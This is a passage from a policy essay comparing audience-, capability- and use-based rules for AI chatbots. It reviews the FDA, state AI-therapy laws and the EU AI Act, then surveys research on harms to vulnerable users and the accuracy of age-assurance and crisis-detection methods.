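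The agency is also loosening some rules. Under its *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot*, makers of certain unauthorized devices, including some for behavioral health, may ask the agency not to enforce particular requirements when providers use the devices under a new Medicare payment model.

### State limits on AI therapy

Several states have tried to close the wellness gap themselves. Three laws from 2025 define the regulated purpose differently, and a law's definition largely determines how easily a company can avoid it.

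Illinois has the strictest of the three. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for paperwork but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law counts any service meant to diagnose, treat or improve mental health as therapy, which is broader than the federal concept of treating a disease. But it exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, so whether the law covers a product still depends a good deal on how the company describes it.

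Nevada mainly regulates how companies describe their AI systems. A company may not represent that its system can provide professional mental or behavioral health care, or program the system to make that claim. This protects a user who would otherwise believe that "Dr. Anna" has a license. But a company can comply by removing the title and leaving the user's conversation with Anna the same.

Utah's law comes closest to solving the problem. It covers a chatbot that holds conversations like those a person would have with a therapist, if the supplier claims it can provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. A supplier that calls its product a stress coach might still be covered, because a court could look at how the product behaves. But the law's duties are modest. The supplier must disclose that the chatbot is AI, and the law limits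 how it may use users' data and advertise to them. A regulator could make a much stronger rule than either Utah or the FDA committee has produced by combining Utah's definition with the committee's demands for evidence.

None of these three laws depends mainly on the user's age. They protect the woman in crisis as an adult seeking help, regardless of what else a provider knows about her. But they may also deprive her of automated therapy, which the FDA's committee thought could help people in rural areas and others with poor access to care.

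### Vulnerability in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk tier has two parts. One covers AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The other covers listed uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and border control. Three provisions of the Act take account of vulnerability, and only two of them concern the high-risk tier.

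Article 5(1)(b) is a conduct rule that bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because an effect is enough, a regulator needn't prove intent. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for larger companies, 7 percent of worldwide turnover if that is more.

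In its February 2025 guidelines on this ban, the European Commission gives examples involving children, such as a toy that dares a child to take growing physical risks for digital rewards and a game that uses unpredictable, personalized rewards to encourage compulsive play. "Age" covers older people as well as children. "Disability" means a long-term impairment, so it probably includes the man's memory loss but may not include a sudden suicidal crisis in a woman with no lasting illness. The social and economic category mostly covers stable circumstances, but the Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count. The tired programmer might therefore qualify if a lender's chatbot exploited his debts.

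Under the guidelines, loneliness doesn't count as a specific social situation, because anyone may experience it. If a company used a companion chatbot to exploit an adult's loneliness, a regulator would have to rely on the separate ban on harmful manipulation. The same tactics used on a lonely 13-year-old could fall under Article 5(1)(b) because of her age.

Of the Act's provisions, Article 7(2) comes closest to using vulnerability as a factor in a use-based tier. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without new legislation if they pose at least as much risk as those already listed. It must consider eleven criteria, including the system's purpose, how far people depend on the outcome, and whether those at risk are in a vulnerable position relative to the organization using the system because of status, authority, knowledge, circumstances or age. The Commission assesses each use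 once, as a whole, rather than separately for each person affected.

The Commission can add a new use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas, and this limit matters more than any of the criteria. Companionship isn't in any of those areas. Software that schools use to grade pupils and steer their learning is already high-risk, but an app the same pupils rely on for companionship is not. The Commission couldn't add the app on the ground of companionship alone, however strong the evidence of harm. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act.

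**Article 9(9)** requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider, as part of managing its risks, whether the system's intended purpose makes it likely to harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. The provider of the school software would have to think about children, while the provider of a mortgage-scoring system would have less reason to. This duty is light compared with Adam's Law, which targets fourteen kinds of output. But the provider must also reduce the risks it finds to an acceptable level and consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use.

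Providers don't yet have to do any of this, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. For the eight listed areas, the duties now begin on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they begin on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when the supporting rules were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The regulation also added two practices to the eight that Article 5 already banned.

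The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has applied since February 2025, so a regulator can already use the Act against a company whose grading software exploits children. But until the end of 2027, the regulator can't use Article 9(9) to make the company consider children before releasing the software.

### Four products under four approaches

The table shows the differences for particular products. The coding agent and the general-purpose assistant run on a frontier model, while the companion app and the robot run on small models. The audience column follows current American laws for children, and the use column follows device law and the AI Act's high-risk list.

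| Product | Audience-based tier | Capability-based tier | Use-based tier | Conduct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent sold to firms | Light: the users are adult employees | Heavy: safety framework, testing, incident reports | Light: ordinary programming isn't a listed use | Covers manipulation, which is rarely the danger here |
| Companion app open to teenagers | Heavy: limits on memory, flattery and simulated romance | Light or none | Light: friendship is neither a medical purpose nor a listed use | Covers exploitation of a user's age |
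| Reminder robot for people with dementia | None, unless legislators add a tier for impaired adults | Light or none | Depends on whether the maker claims a medical purpose | Covers exploitation of a disability, but not honest mistakes |
| General-purpose assistant | Heavy if minors can use it | Heavy | Light until someone gives it a specific purpose | Covers every conversation |

An audience-based tier misses the coding agent's main danger, an attack on outsiders' computers. It also misses the robot as long as "vulnerable" means "under 18" in practice. Legislators could cover the robot with a tier for products aimed at people with dementia. The robot would be easy to place in that tier because its maker advertises who it is for, but such cases are rare.

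If rules were tiered by capability, the companion app and the robot would both avoid the stricter rules. A small model can repeatedly tell a child that it misses them, and a robot needs hardly any intelligence to remind someone to take a tablet at the wrong hour.

Use-based tiers work poorly for the general-purpose assistant. Under the AI Act, a business that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, so a company that used the assistant to reject job applicants would have those duties. The woman who uses it privately as a therapist is not a business, and her use doesn't move the assistant into the high-risk tier. Foreseeable misuse matters only for systems already in that tier. The provider may know that many people use the assistant as she does, but that knowledge changes little as long as the provider doesn't offer the assistant for therapy.

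The robot is the case that use-based tiers ought to handle best. Suppose it tells a man to take his heart tablet a second time because it failed to record the first dose. The robot hasn't exploited him, so a ban on exploitation doesn't apply. Only testing before sale would have found the fault. Whether anyone must do that testing depends on the maker's claims and on the country. The IMDRF notes that aids for people with disabilities are medical devices in some jurisdictions but not in others. In the United States, the FDA doesn't enforce device rules against software that gives reminders to people recovering from addiction, because it considers the risk low. A maker that sold its robot as "company and gentle reminders for seniors" would have a fair chance of similar treatment, although a missed reminder about heart medicine can kill. Under Utah's test, the maker's wording would matter less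 than what the man's daughter reasonably thought she was buying.

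## Is harm concentrated in the groups the law would name?

A tier of rules for children or people with dementia can reduce only the harm those people suffer. That may be a small share of the total harm, even if each of them is in far more danger than other users.

Suppose 100 million people use an assistant, and 2 million of them belong to a high-risk group. In a year, the assistant seriously harms 1 in 1,000 people in the group and 1 in 20,000 of the other 98 million. That makes 2,000 cases inside the group and 4,900 outside it. People in the group face twenty times the risk of people outside it, but 71 percent of the cases occur outside it. Epidemiologists have known this pattern since the 1980s, when Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at a small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at a large one.

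If a group makes up 2% of users, everyone else outnumbers it 49 to 1, so its members would suffer half the harm only if their risk were 49 times everyone else's. If the group made up 10% of users, nine times the risk would be enough.

A stricter tier for the high-risk group could still be worthwhile. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk for everyone it covers. Imposing it on the high-risk group would prevent 1,000 cases a year, or one for every 2,000 people restricted. Imposing it on everyone else would prevent 2,450 cases a year, but only one for every 40,000 people restricted. Whether it should cover everyone then depends on how much people lose by being restricted.

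These risk figures are invented, and no company is known to have published real ones. Researchers have measured parts of the problem: how safe the same answer is for different people, how a few weeks of chatting with an AI affects them, and how many users show signs of distress.

### Advice on health and money

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the same answer can be riskier for some users. The researchers put 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a client's profile.

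When the judge had no profile of the user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When the profile showed that the user was highly vulnerable, the score fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for all three models and on both health and financial questions. For users of low vulnerability, the score stayed at 5 or rose towards 6. For users of medium vulnerability, it fell by about a point on health questions and did not fall on financial ones.

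Telling the chatbot more closed only part of this gap. The researchers asked regular chatbot users which of 14 facts about themselves they would be most likely to mention, and asked the professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. The two lists largely matched. On health, an average of 4.5 of the top five facts were the same. But adding as many as five facts to the question raised the score for highly vulnerable clients only from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile.

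The judge is the study's main weakness. Kempermann and colleagues refined its instructions over several rounds but didn't check its ratings against those of human experts, and they advise caution about the exact size of the gap. Some of the drop was also bound to happen, because the professionals were told to give highly vulnerable clients several problems at once, such as heavy debt, isolation and chronic illness, and the judge was told to consider how likely and how severe any harm would be. The second finding, that ordinary disclosure didn't remove the difference, probably matters more.

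The study concerns susceptibility and can't show what share of the harm falls on each group, because the researchers chose how many clients of each kind to include. But it suggests that a law based on age would miss much of the danger. A 40-year-old woman with diabetes, no savings and nobody to ask for help could easily count as highly vulnerable in this study, but the American chatbot laws treat her as an ordinary adult.

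### Loneliness and dependence

Legislators worry more about companion chatbots than about bad financial advice, and researchers have tested these chatbots in randomized trials, which assign people to conditions by chance so that a later difference is probably due to the condition. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested most directly whether vulnerable people are affected more. For 21 days, 183 adults spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. At the end, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives.

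The researchers then divided the 78 people who finished the chatbot condition into two groups, using their scores for loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions. The 31 more vulnerable people didn't report a greater effect on their relationships than the other 47. This is some evidence that harm isn't concentrated among vulnerable people, but with groups so small, a standard calculation suggests that the study could reliably detect only a large difference, of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The comparison also didn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so it would have counted a friendship that improved the same as one that suffered.

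People who said on the first day that they wanted company or support tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. Loneliness didn't predict how human the chatbot seemed. If this is right, companion chatbots most affect people who are looking for someone to talk to that week, a group that a legislature would find hard to define.

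*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) also found no specially affected group in its trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app for students. The app's effects didn't differ significantly by demographic group or by the students' initial mental health. But Flourish encourages its users to do things with other people, so the result may not apply to an AI companion that takes up time they could spend with others.

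*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), however, cites earlier research in which heavy, emotionally dependent use made loneliness worse, particularly for people with little human support. An average across all users can hide this harm if others benefit. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) quotes some companion users who say chatbots made their loneliness easier to bear, and one who spent hours talking to them and called it "an unhealthy coping mechanism".

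The largest of these trials found signs of dependence in the general population. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one. They also randomly assigned each person to talk about either personal matters or politics.

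The researchers looked for people who felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, even though they were enjoying them less. They treat this pattern as a sign that dependence is forming, and about 23 percent of participants showed it. One extra person developed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. The relationship-seeking versions made no measurable difference to participants' emotional or social health over the month.

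One in 11 is a lot for a sample of ordinary adults, although the pattern is statistical, not a diagnosis. It suggests that rules about simulated affection should cover adults as well as minors. But Kirk and colleagues report the figure for the whole sample, so the risk may be spread unevenly. For example, the average would be the same if the AI caused the pattern in half of the loneliest tenth of people and in about 1 in 22 of the rest. The loneliest tenth would then account for 55 percent of the cases. The researchers also point to reports of mental health crises as a sign that vulnerable users may suffer a kind of harm their trial didn't find.

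*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to identifying who fares worst. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text or voice and on different kinds of topic. People who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for their starting scores.

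People who formed strong attachments to others, or who avoided their own emotions, were lonelier at the end, and those who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent. But the results were mixed for people who were already struggling. Personal conversations were associated with less socializing among people who already socialized little, but with less dependence among people who started out more dependent.

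These findings are exploratory. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose month was going badly may have talked more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Even so, attachment and emotional avoidance are plausible risk factors, and an age check would reveal neither.

### Harm from ordinary use

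All of these trials concern chatting that is at least partly social. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied people more like the programmer. Of their 625 American ChatGPT users, 84 percent used it most often for productivity. The researchers paid some participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the others for one day, and used a browser extension to block access.

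The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small change that would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person. Some explained that they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended, but the researchers found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

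If the result holds up, some of the harm from AI falls on people whom no audience-based tier would cover, through uses that no legislator would think of restricting. An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation matters little to one person but could add up to a great deal across hundreds of millions. Legislators may still reasonably decide that this harm isn't the law's business, since people have always been free to look something up instead of asking someone they know.

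The trial has some weaknesses. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent) than the two-week group (14 percent), although the result was similar when the researchers corrected for this. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most. That would make the trial a poor guide to the most vulnerable users, who might gain more from a break or find it harder to bear.

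People benefited more from a break if they had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not if they used AI for longer each day. The second result seems at odds with Fang and colleagues' findings about heavy use. To explain the first, Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over time. A company already knows how long each user has had an account, so a rule could depend on that without anyone being asked their age. However, one exploratory result would be weak evidence for such a rule.

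### Young people

None of these trials tested 13-year-olds, though most of the statutes are about children. The best recent evidence on young people is a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and this group reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warn that they can't tell whether loneliness led young people to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explains both.

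The survey doesn't show that the young are unusual either, since it included nobody over 22. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33 percent of their British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Their definition is broader than Gallup's, so the match between the two figures is partly a coincidence. In the United States, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts significant emotional or social use of AI at 27 percent of online adults. Younger people are more likely to use AI this way. In the British sample, the odds fell by about 2 percent with each year of age, so they were roughly 50 percent higher at 25 than at 45. If susceptibility and severity were the same at all ages, that difference in exposure would be far too small to put most of the harm among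 the young.

Children may well be more susceptible, for the reasons supporters of audience-based tiers give, but no trial described here has tested this.

A law could instead name the lonely, but that would not narrow it much, because nearly half of young adults report loneliness (Parker, 2026, *Nearly half of young adults report loneliness in eight-country study*). If half of a population is in the protected group, even a modest extra risk puts most of the harm in that group, but the law then has to cover half the population. Gallup's results suggest a narrower group. The characteristic that stood out among young people with no friendships of any kind was having no trusted adult outside the family. A chatbot that encourages secrecy might endanger a 13-year-old in that position, but a law based on age alone would not distinguish her from a classmate who has such an adult.

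### Suicidal crises and psychosis

The best figures on the most serious harms come from the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15 percent of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that this amounts to 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

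OpenAI warns that its figures may change substantially. The signs are so rare that small detection errors can distort the figures. If only 0.05 percent of users were planning suicide, a system that found all of them but also wrongly flagged 1 in every 1,000 other users would report about 0.15 percent, and two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms. The categories also overlap, so adding them together would count some users more than once.

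The figures also count distress rather than harm. Many of these people were presumably suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful. But the figures do give the rough size of the group that a bad answer could endanger most. A chatbot that responds badly to talk of suicide mainly endangers people who talk about suicide, so this harm is probably very concentrated, in roughly 1 user in 670 in any week.

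But what these users have in common is a crisis, which can happen at any age. OpenAI published no breakdown by age. If minors were a tenth of users and as likely as adults to be in crisis, nine-tenths of these conversations would be with adults. Minors would account for half only if they were nine times as likely as adults to have one. The states that require a crisis protocol for every user are therefore probably right to base the rule on crisis rather than age, provided that companies can recognize a crisis when it happens.

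OpenAI's reported results from a ChatGPT update support this. The company estimates that the update to its default model cut the replies that fell short of its standards by 65 percent in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 percent in conversations showing emotional reliance. The change mostly benefits a very small group, but it was made for everyone, with no proof of age required. These estimates are OpenAI's own measurements against its own standards, and the clinicians who reviewed replies for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Even if the estimates are right, fewer bad replies may not mean fewer deaths.

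### What lawsuits can show

Individual cases have moved legislators more than any other evidence. Adam Raine was a teenager who killed himself, and his parents believe a chatbot played a part. If the allegations are correct, a case like his shows that this kind of harm can occur, and the messages his family can produce may show how. It can't show how often such harm occurs or to whom.

Lawsuits are a biased sample of injuries. Suppose chatbots contributed to 100 deaths in a year, 20 of them among teenagers. Half of the teenagers' families sued, because the parents had access to the child's phone and a lawyer willing to take the case, but only 5 percent of the adults' families did. That would produce ten lawsuits about teenagers and four about adults. Anyone who read only the court filings would conclude that most of the victims were teenagers, when four-fifths were adults. The real bias might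 be larger, smaller, or in the opposite direction.

Individual cases are legitimate evidence of how severe a harm can be. A child's death is so much worse than two weeks of slightly greater loneliness that legislators can reasonably act on a few deaths without waiting to learn how common they are. But those deaths don't show that a duty should stop at 18, since an adult's suicide is just as final.

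### Older people

There is even less evidence about older users. In the only relevant trial result, older participants in the study by Fang and colleagues were slightly more likely to be emotionally dependent on the chatbot after four weeks. But the average age was 40, and if the ages followed a bell curve, only about 15 of the 981 participants would have been over 65. The finding may therefore be about people in their fifties.

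*GrandGuard*, the list of chatbot risks to older users, drew on 25 documented cases. Like lawsuits, these cases help identify what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Older people may also have used AI for companionship less so far, if the age pattern in Britain holds elsewhere. That could offset a higher susceptibility to harm, but nobody can say which effect is larger.

A criminal who uses a chatbot to write to pensioners, pretending to be a grandson in trouble, harms people who may never have used one. Special duties towards older users wouldn't apply to the criminal's account, even though the victims are old. Those duties could help when a chatbot steers an older user into a bad investment. Statistics on fraud against older people would need to separate these two kinds of case before a legislature could use them to design such duties.

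None of the trials specifically recruited people with memory loss. Researchers therefore know least about the man who keeps asking about his tablets, although the possible harm to him, a double dose of heart medicine, is among the easiest to describe. A trial couldn't ethically let him take a double dose, but researchers could give an assistant transcripts in which a simulated patient repeats the question after an hour, and count how often it detects the repetition.

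### Data that would settle the question

Bigger trials won't be enough to measure serious harms. In the example of the 100 million users, researchers running a trial with 2,000 participants would expect two cases in a year even if every participant came from the high-risk group, and about one case in ten years if they all came from outside it. Trials can measure loneliness and dependence, which are common. The most useful step for studying these would be to recruit enough lonely, distressed and older people to compare them with everyone else, and to decide on the comparison before seeing the results. Trials with children would need particular care, but researchers could avoid exposing a child to anything new by randomly assigning a reduction in use, as Zhao and colleagues did with adults.

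Simulated users can fill another part of the gap. A researcher could hold the same long conversation with a chatbot while posing as a 13-year-old, a 35-year-old and an 80-year-old, and compare its replies. This could show differences in exposure but not in susceptibility, because it wouldn't measure how the replies affect a real child.

Regulators need counts of deaths, overdoses and psychiatric emergencies among all users. Companies would have to report serious incidents in a common format, with the person's age band and any known signs of crisis or impairment, and coroners and hospitals would have to record when a chatbot was involved. Companies would also have to publish how many users they have in each age band and how long those users spend with the product, because regulators can't calculate rates of harm from incident counts alone. The ages would often be estimates, and someone would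 still have to judge whether the chatbot contributed to each injury.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Kempermann and colleagues argue that if the Act came to cover services like ChatGPT, researchers could study real conversations, including long ones and those in which the chatbot remembers the user. They also suggest that users could donate their conversations, though volunteers may not resemble the people at greatest risk.

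Comparing minors' share of a chatbot's users with their share of the people it seriously injured could answer the question. Suppose minors were 10 percent of users and 60 percent of the injured. Their risk would be more than thirteen times an adult's, a strong argument for strict duties that protect only minors. If they were 15 percent of the injured, their risk would be only about 1.6 times an adult's, and a law that protected only them would not cover 85 percent of the injured.

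## Can a provider tell who is vulnerable?

Even if minors suffer most of the serious harm from chatbots, strict duties towards them would protect only those a provider recognizes as minors, and would also restrict adults it mistakes for minors. Age is the easiest form of vulnerability to check, because governments record dates of birth. Establishing a user's age or age band, by any method, is called *age assurance*.

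### Five ways to check an age

In the most familiar method, the user photographs a passport or driver's license, and software reads the date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. The user then takes a selfie or short video, which the software compares with the photo on the document so that a child can't use her father's license. The checking company tells the chatbot provider whether the user is over 18. This works well for adults who have ID and are willing to show it.

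Facial age estimation doesn't require identity documents. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), which covers part of a trial funded by the Australian government, divides it into four steps. A camera captures the user's face. A model trained on people of known ages analyzes features such as skin texture and bone structure. The system reports an age, or just whether the user is over the age limit, and then deletes the image. The software doesn't try to identify the person, as Rijo notes in *Explaining facial age estimation* (2026).

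A provider can also infer age from behavior. It trains a model on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, then uses the model to score how closely every other account resembles a minor's. ChatGPT's system uses the times of day when an account is active, how long it has existed and the age the user gave at sign-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. Most users never notice this check, and the provider can repeat it as often as it likes.

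A device or app-store signal, such as the one in California's Digital Age Assurance Act, gives apps an age bracket based on the age someone entered when setting up the phone or tablet. The age only has to be entered once for all apps, but the signal is wrong if the entry is wrong, and someone other than the intended user may be using the device.

The last method is a cryptographic proof, which can show that someone is over 18 without revealing anything else. A simple version uses a *hash function*, which turns any input into a random-looking string from which nobody can practically recover the input. Suppose the programmer is 35 and his bank has already seen his passport. The proof then works as follows.

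1. The bank picks a secret random string, hashes it 35 times and signs the result. It gives the programmer the secret and the signed result.
2. To prove that he is at least 18, his phone hashes the secret 35 − 18 = 17 times and sends the output to the chatbot provider, along with the signed result.
3. The provider hashes that output 18 more times. If it now matches the signed result, he is at least 18.

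The provider can't tell whether a user who passes the over-18 check is 19 or 90. A 13-year-old's signed result is only 13 hashes away from her secret, so to pass she would have to run the hash function backwards five times.

### Errors near the age limit

The Australian trial tested facial age estimation mainly on school students. With an age limit of 16, the method was poor at distinguishing people just under the limit from people just over it.

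| True age | Wrongly passed as 16 or over | Wrongly blocked as under 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 38% | |
| 14 | 59% | |
| 15 | 73% | |
| 16 | | 14% |
| 17 | | 9% |

These figures combine the results for six companies' systems, after the testers left out two that did consistently badly. The commentary beside the table gives lower rates for wrongly blocked 16- and 17-year-olds (8.5 and 2.6 percent), so the figures need some caution. But the pattern isn't surprising, because the systems misjudged 15-year-olds' ages by an average of three years, and a 15-year-old is at most a year below the limit.

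The Age Check Certification Scheme calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect facial estimation to enforce an exact age, and recommends a buffer. A service for adults might accept people who look 21 or over, reject those who look under 15, and send everyone in between to another check, such as an ID document. Few children then get through, but many young adults have to complete the second check.

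The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested software that estimates age from faces on about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. Under the Challenge-25 rule, a system passes only people who appear to be 25 or over. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated to August 2025) reports that the best algorithm wrongly passed about 2 percent of 17-year-olds in the immigration-office photos, while the worst passed 52 percent. The best algorithm also passed only 10 percent of 20-year-olds, so the other 90 percent would have needed a second check even though they were adults.

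Raising the estimated age required to pass lets fewer minors through but sends more adults to a second check. One of the better algorithms passed 2.7 percent of 17-year-olds at Challenge-25 and 0.6 percent at Challenge-28. The share of adults it sent to a second check rose from 14 to 20 percent, with every age from 18 to 71 weighted equally. That share would be much higher for a chatbot popular with students, because more of its adult users are young.

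NIST has kept adding algorithms, and in May 2026 the lowest false-positive rate in its Challenge-25 test was 1.7 percent, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But laws that divide minors into age bands require more precision than this test measures. California, for example, treats 16- and 17-year-olds differently from younger children. On visa photos of 13-year-olds, the best algorithms that Hanaoka and colleagues tested were wrong by an average of 1.7 years, and the worst by almost nine.

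### Whose age the software gets wrong

In the Australian trial, age estimates were off by an average of 2.6 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.0 years for those with the darkest. The testers considered this acceptable because no group's error was more than a quarter above the average. They also found that estimates were less accurate for older adults, and had too few First Nations participants to draw firm conclusions about them.

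An age-estimation algorithm's average error can differ only slightly between groups while the share of minors it wrongly passes differs widely. One algorithm in the NIST evaluation classified 17 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa as 25 or over, but only 2 percent of boys born there and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. If a chatbot provider used it, those girls would be the most likely to get the adult version by mistake. Other algorithms did worst on different groups.

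Biometric Update reports that the gaps are narrowing among the newest entries. In February 2026, an algorithm from the company ROC had the lowest average error of any for West Africans of both sexes, 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men (*ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*). But the rankings still change with demographics, image resolution and the age limit (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*). A regulator therefore can't approve one algorithm as the best for every product.

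### ChatGPT's guesses

On January 20, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that it was rolling out age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version without romantic language or implied feelings, for every user under 18 it can detect (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI's predictions can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may suddenly get the teen version. That user receives an email and can prove their age through Persona, an outside company, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

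TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have complained about being stuck in the teenage version and about having to give up privacy to get out of it. Their complaints show that the mistake happens but not how often, since people the system classifies correctly have little reason to write about it. A child mistakenly given the adult version is even less likely to complain.

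Mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid even with good software. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its test correctly identifies 95 percent of the minors and 90 percent of the adults. It would still misclassify 5,000 minors and 90,000 adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 90,000 | 810,000 |

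Almost half of the 185,000 people flagged are adults. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces about as many flags as correctly flagging most minors. If minors were only 3 percent of users, the same test would flag 28,500 minors and 97,000 adults, so adults would make up 77 percent of those flagged.

If a second check lets 80 percent of the wrongly flagged adults prove their age, only 18,000 remain in the children's version. But the other 72,000 have given a selfie or an identity document to a company they may never have heard of. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reported that when OpenAI first announced its plans, it called this "a privacy compromise for adults" that it considered worthwhile.

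### Getting round the check

A child can get around an age check by giving a false date of birth, using her mother's account, asking an older brother to look into the camera or switching to an app that doesn't check. After Britain began to require age checks for some online material in July 2025, some users got past the facial check on the chat platform Discord by showing it a character from the video game *Death Stranding*.

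The Australian testers found that age-check companies were actively working on ways to detect masks, photos of photos, and fake video sent to the software in place of the camera's. NIST's evaluation doesn't measure the effect of disguises, cosmetics or other attempts to deceive the software. Its error rates therefore describe people who aren't trying to cheat, though a 15-year-old who wants the adult version may well try to.

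Behavioral inference has an advantage here because it continues after login. If the 13-year-old borrows her mother's account and asks about eighth-grade algebra every afternoon, a provider may notice. A document check would miss her, because it would only have confirmed that her mother is an adult. However, the mother could then lose the adult version of her own account. Inference is also probably weakest on a new account, when the provider has seen almost none of the user's behavior.

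### Recognizing a crisis

A woman who writes that she can't see the point of going on doesn't need to reveal her age to get help, but the provider has to recognize what her message means. Typically, a *classifier*, a model trained on labeled examples, scores the conversation for signs of suicidal thinking, and the system responds if the score passes a cut-off. But the same sentence might come from a novelist, a nursing student or someone frustrated with a spreadsheet.

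Users in crisis are also much rarer than young users, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, or 1,500 in every million. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would produce 1,350 true flags and 9,985 false ones, so only about 12 percent of its flags would be right. It would also miss 150 people in crisis. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.14 percent.

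Some real detectors do better. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis chat messages* (Swaminathan et al., 2023) describes one built to screen patients' messages to an American telehealth company for suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence. On about 102,000 messages from October 2022, it flagged 98 percent of the crisis messages, and 66 percent of its flags were right. Specialists saw the flagged messages within about ten minutes, compared with nine hours before.

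That result may not carry over to a general-purpose assistant, because patients who write to a mental health service have little reason to send it fiction or dark jokes. For 66 percent of its flags to be right among the million users, a detector that catches 90 percent of crises could wrongly flag only about 0.07 percent of the other users. The telehealth system's results also varied with the messages it was tested on. Only 35 percent of its flags were right on an earlier test set of 481 messages.

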